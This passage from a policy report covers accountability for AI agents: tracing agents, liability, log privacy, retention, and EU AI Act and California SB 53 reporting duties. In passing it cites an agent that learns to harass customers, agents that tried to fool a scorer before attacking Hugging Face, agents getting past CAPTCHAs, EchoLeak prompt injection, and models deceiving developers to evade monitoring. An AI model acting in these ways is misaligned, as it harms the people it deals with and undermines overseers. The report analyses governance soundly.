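The cases so far involve a company that serves either the agent or its model. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can run an agent without such a company. No deployer then attaches an identifier, and the only complete activity log is whatever the user chooses to keep. Someone can also combine systems from several companies, none of which sees enough to recognise the resulting agent.

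Chocron and colleagues exclude self-hosted models from their protocol but include open models served by a hosting company. They argue that even malicious users tend to choose hosted models, which are easier to use and more capable. One person, for example, used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies. But the difference in capability may not keep malicious users on hosted models for long. According to the Singapore document, open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability.

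Chan and colleagues consider other companies that could insist on identifiers or logs, such as compute providers, which supply the hardware. A very large group of agents uses enough computing power for the provider to notice, and the provider could then ask the customer to prove that such measures are in place. Providers could also help after an incident. In the Amap case, outsiders traced the agents to Tencent's cloud and found signs that they were running on the infrastructure of Hunyuan, Tencent's own AI models. Tencent's records would be the obvious place to confirm who was in charge of the agents. Compute providers can't help when users run agents on their own hardware, and they may not notice a single agent running a scam on a rented server.

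Tool providers can reach more of these agents, because an agent usually needs someone else's service to do anything of consequence. A bank could refuse any agent without an identifier from a trusted deployer, but the agent could bypass the bank's interface for software and use its website as a person would. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to keep bots out, are a weak defence. *FP-Agent* notes that browsing agents can reason their way through them. The bank could demand proof of a human identity for risky actions, but it would then have to detect forged and stolen documents. Strict requirements would also push users towards a few approved deployers, which would reduce privacy and competition.

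Chan and colleagues also consider making identifiers voluntary but easy to adopt. Free software could add them to agents that people run themselves, and an independent body could certify them, as the nonprofit Let's Encrypt issues free security certificates to websites. Liability law could also count compliance in a user's favour if their agent causes harm. These measures might well persuade a careful business, but they give someone who expects never to be found much less reason to comply.

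### From an account to a liable party

Investigators who find the account may still not know who was using the agent. The account holder may be a business that has built the model into its own product and must then work out which of its customers was using the agent. Or someone may have stolen the account. Even if investigators identify the right person, a court still has to decide whether that person is at fault.

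Arbel and colleagues call the task of tying an AI's action to a human "thin" identification. They consider it a necessary first step, after which the law may or may not hold that human liable. In their example, set in 2030, a householder taps "Yes" when an agent offers to improve a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and brings in some cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission.

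The householder is easy to find but knew almost nothing about what the agents were doing. An outside mapping service may have wrongly told the agents that the network was open to the public, or one of the sub-agents may have assumed it was. Arbel and colleagues argue that nobody can begin to assess negligence without knowing which agent acted and who sent it.

An outsider may also have caused the harm. In an indirect prompt injection such as EchoLeak, tracing the account leads to the agent's owner, but the attacker who wrote the hidden instructions caused the harm more directly. Even a person who is clearly liable may live abroad, have died or be unable to pay.

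Partly for these reasons, Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. Victims could sue the company in its own name, and it could sign contracts or take other legal actions only with a digital certificate that identifies it. This would work best for contracts and property, where the other party can insist on seeing the certificate. It would help less when an agent breaks into a computer, because the agent wouldn't need to show one.

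To decide between the user, the deployer and the developer, a court also needs evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because the account it ran under can be the same whoever is responsible. Chocron and colleagues give the example of a company that tells an agent to reduce cancellations. The agent discovers that making customers feel guilty works, and begins to harass them. If the log shows that the company told the agent to pressure customers who tried to leave, the case against the company is strong. If the company asked only for fewer cancellations, and the developer knew from testing that the model tended to harass people, the developer bears more of the responsibility.

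## Who should keep and see the logs, and what does the law require?

The log that might settle the cancellations case would also contain the company's instructions to its agent, the customers' names and whatever they said while trying to cancel. Most of this is irrelevant to the dispute. Chan and colleagues argue that as agents take over more of what people do, information about an agent comes close to being information about its user.

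If an agent books someone's travel, does their shopping and answers their email for a year, its log would show where they went and with whom, what they could afford and what they decided against. It would also reveal more of their reasons than a browsing history does, because people rarely tell a browser why they want something. A company's log could contain draft contracts or the highest price the company would pay a supplier. Logs may also cover people who never used the agent. If a user gives an agent a folder containing other people's personal information, the log may count as personal data under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

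Agents may also be easier to watch than people because their activity passes through the deployer. A government that wanted to follow someone's affairs could go to one company instead of a bank, a phone network and an airline. Chan and colleagues also worry that deployers themselves could abuse these records.

Extending visibility to agents that people run themselves could make this worse. A handful of companies dominate the market for rented computing power, so monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. Those companies may also have weak security. If banks and booking sites accept agents only from certified deployers, users have to accept those deployers' terms. The terms could include far more logging than is justified, because a government demands it or because the deployers have too much influence over their regulator. The approved agents may also not work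 well in a user's language. One failure can do more damage when more people depend on the same few deployers.

Chan and colleagues suggest requiring identifiers only for risky services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens, and giving business use priority over personal use. They also want more openness about what data companies collect and how often governments request it.

### Matching access to the purpose

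The 2024 proposal would limit access to existing records by granularity and quantity, so that nobody gets more of either than a legitimate purpose requires. Granularity is the amount of detail: totals only (aggregated), individual records without names (de-identified), or records that name the user (identifiable). Quantity is the number of records: all of them, those that match an approved search, or particular ones that someone has given a compelling reason to see.

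| Who is asking | Granularity | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator counting agents' payments | Aggregated | Totals computed from all records |
| A researcher studying a common malfunction | De-identified | Records that match an approved search |
| An investigator of one fraud | Identifiable | The suspect's records, on request |

The regulator doesn't need to see any individual payment, because deployers can do the counting. Even totals can give someone away, though, if only one or two people fall into a category. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to a statistic so that it depends very little on any one person. Suppose the count includes at most 50 payments per user, and the privacy parameter ε is 0.5. One user's records can then change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^0.5, or about 1.65. The standard method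 of adding noise gives an average error of:

50 / 0.5 = 100 payments

This error hardly matters in a total of two million payments, but it makes the published figure useless for a category with only 12. Pustozerova and colleagues raise the same difficulty for incident reports, where a rare combination of categories may either identify someone or disappear in the noise. So a regulator can use such totals to follow common activity, but would probably miss the first few cases of a new harm.

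The fraud investigator needs full records that name the user, but only for the suspect's agent and the relevant dates. Chan and colleagues would require the investigator to show a compelling need, get approval from an independent adjudicator, or both. If the investigator doesn't know which account to ask for, the model company can search for the account, as in the tracing protocol.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission collects identifying information about traders above a certain size so that it can combine their data across accounts and brokers. A regulator might need similar information to notice that one person was running hundreds of AI agents through several deployers.

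Removing a user's name from a log may not hide their identity. A travel log without the name still shows the user's home airport, their employer's office and the date of a family wedding, and a colleague could probably work out whose it is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on de-anonymisation attacks as a reason for concern even when companies replace names or publish only aggregates. Pustozerova and colleagues describe one way to attack aggregates. Someone who knows the rules for publishing them could file carefully designed reports, then combine the published totals with public information to infer details of a competitor's incident.

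An adjudicator can refuse requests for more data than the requester needs. Chan and colleagues also suggest data trusts, in which users or their accountable representatives decide how others may use the data. Both measures restrict who can open the archive, but neither offers protection if someone steals it. Collecting less data limits what a thief can take, which is one reason to let the amount of logging rise with risk. But collecting less also leaves investigators with less evidence, and nobody knows in advance which records they will need.

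Pustozerova and colleagues reduce this conflict somewhat by separating what a company logs from what it discloses. Investigators may need the full log, but a public report doesn't have to include it. Limiting disclosure matters for security as well as privacy, because an attacker might cause an incident just to force a company to reveal secrets in its report. They suggest that reports use fixed categories instead of free text, with different levels of detail for the public, for researchers trying to reproduce the incident, and for courts.

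### How long companies keep logs

Some harms take years to appear, so investigators would like companies to keep logs for a long time. Privacy and the cost of storage are reasons to delete them sooner. According to Ezell and colleagues, under Anthropic's 2025 terms the company would store inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, an agreement not to store their inputs and outputs by default.

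The two-year period helps with misuse that the company detects, but not with ordinary mistakes. Suppose the user who wanted San Jose, California, had booked two months ahead. Under a 30-day rule, the deployer would have deleted the log before the user discovered the mistake at the airport.

Ezell and colleagues recommend storing complete logs for an initial period and extending it if an investigation needs more time. They would also allow a longer initial period where incidents are more likely or more serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's accounts, or reads about weapons. A longer initial period is more useful for delayed harms, because an extension works only if someone notices the problem before the first period ends.

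Ezell and colleagues concede that a thorough investigation may be impossible under zero data retention. They hope that strict eligibility rules will at least reduce misuse, although vetting customers does little to prevent accidents. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that some business customers could also turn off safety filters, which removes another chance to catch a problem. The customer can still keep its own log, but it then holds the main evidence about an agent whose actions it may be liable for.

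Deletion policies also have exceptions. Anthropic's terms allowed longer storage where the law required it, and zero data retention had a similar exception. In 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. Most of the people in those chats had nothing to do with the dispute. A court could issue the same kind of order for logs that a company keeps for safety investigations, even if the company had promised to use them only for safety.

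### Duties to keep logs

Laws can require companies to keep logs, report incidents, or both. Sidhu and colleagues found no consistent approach to monitoring and reporting across the frameworks they reviewed. The main duties in the EU and California are as follows.

| Rule | Who must comply | Keep logs | Report incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk systems | Build in automatic logging | – |
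| EU AI Act, Article 19 | Providers of high-risk systems | At least six months | – |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Organisations using high-risk systems | At least six months | Inform providers and authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | – | Within 2, 10 or 15 days |
| EU code of practice, Commitment 9 | Signatories with the most powerful general-purpose models | – | To the EU's AI Office |
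| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | – | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |

The AI Act and the 2024 proposal define "deployer" differently. In the Act, the provider develops a system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work. For the hiring agent, the software company would be the provider and the employer would be the deployer.

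*Article 12*, as published by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep any logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. *Article 26*, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, places the same duty on the employer. Bias in hiring can take years to appear, so a suitable period for a hiring agent is arguably much longer than six months. But Article 19 also lets data protection law override the minimum, so the conflict between investigation and privacy remains.

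These duties cover only high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review, Annex III of the Act lists stand-alone high-risk uses, including employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Booking a holiday is not among these uses, so Article 12 probably would not have required a log of the wrong ticket.

Even where Article 12 applies, it doesn't specify most of what a log must contain. It lists fields only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record when each use began and ended, which database was searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the Act lists no such fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or delegation to other agents. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even logs of tool calls, model versions and errors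 are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together. Many failures in such work come from confusion about who was responsible for what, or from poor human oversight. For example, a log may show that a recruiter approved a rejection but not whether the recruiter had read the application.

The duties to keep logs were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Lawmakers blamed delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

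A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Companies update agents often, so how long an agent stays exempt will depend on which updates count as significant.

### Duties to report incidents

Article 73 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, a provider must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. It must also investigate the incident and tell the authorities before altering the system in ways that could affect a later assessment of the causes. This helps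 protect evidence, but Article 73 does not mention logs.

It is unclear how much the reporting duty currently covers. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, but the 2026 amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. The exemption for existing systems may narrow the duty further. The European Commission was supposed to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September, according to its *AI Act* (2025) consultation page. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed the guidance as a draft after the 2026 amendment.

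Reporting also depends on what counts as an incident. The EU's definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A hiring agent that illegally discriminated could qualify, but someone would first have to discover the bias. Pustozerova and colleagues note that a vulnerability such as EchoLeak qualifies only if it leads to one of these harms. Companies also cannot rely on software to find every incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

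Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. The 2026 amendment did not postpone this duty, and the code of practice sets out how to comply with it. The code's third draft, which Ezell and colleagues describe, called for a root cause analysis and an account of the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A company that had kept few logs might have little to report. But according to Pustozerova and colleagues, the code recognises that companies cannot gather all the information after an incident.

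The AI Office also receives incident reports about systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. These systems probably include many agents from the large model companies. Under the 2026 amendment, the Office can demand information from companies that build such systems and inspect them. If they refuse, it can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of their average daily income or turnover.

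The amended Act also lets bodies that protect fundamental rights request records. A national equality body investigating a hiring agent could ask the authority that supervises AI systems for documentation, and that authority could request it from the software company or the employer. The equality body must need the information for its work. This process resembles the access on request that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, but requests go through a public authority, and the Act does not set out the proposal's levels of detail.

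California's SB 53 covers a narrower set of events, which it calls critical safety incidents. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury caused by theft of a model's weights (the parameters it learned in training) or by loss of control over the model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been harmed. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The agents that tried to fool a scorer before attacking Hugging Face are a borderline case, because they were in a test, but it was designed to test hacking rather than to provoke deception.

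New York's RAISE Act has adopted California's definition. An earlier version would have set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. A developer could hardly recognise the deception both laws now cover without some record of what its model did. A duty to report can therefore give companies a reason to keep logs, even without a separate duty to keep them.

Companies may still avoid recording information that could be used against them. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about liability discourages thorough reporting. Pustozerova and colleagues recommend the EU's approach to aviation reporting, which combines compulsory and voluntary reports, removes identifying details and avoids punishing people for reporting.

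### Guidance for agents and the influence of the 2024 proposal

Standards bodies have not yet filled the gaps in these laws. Pustozerova and colleagues describe relevant international standards from ISO and IEC, including one on making AI systems controllable from outside and one on how people can oversee their operation. Standards for communication between agents are still in development. Sidhu and colleagues cite 2023 guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, to support keeping organisational records, such as which safeguards a company had documented and who could approve changes. The *Singapore Consensus* calls for much more detailed agent logs, but it sets research priorities and has no legal force.

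The European Commission proposed the EU's logging rule in 2021, so the 2024 proposal by Chan and colleagues did not inspire it. Chan and colleagues cite the 2021 draft of the AI Act, and the final Act is dated 13 June 2024, a week after the conference where their paper appeared. The paper's influence is easier to trace in research. Ezell and colleagues cite it when they discuss how to balance investigators' need for complete logs against cost and privacy, although Ezell and Chan co-wrote both papers.
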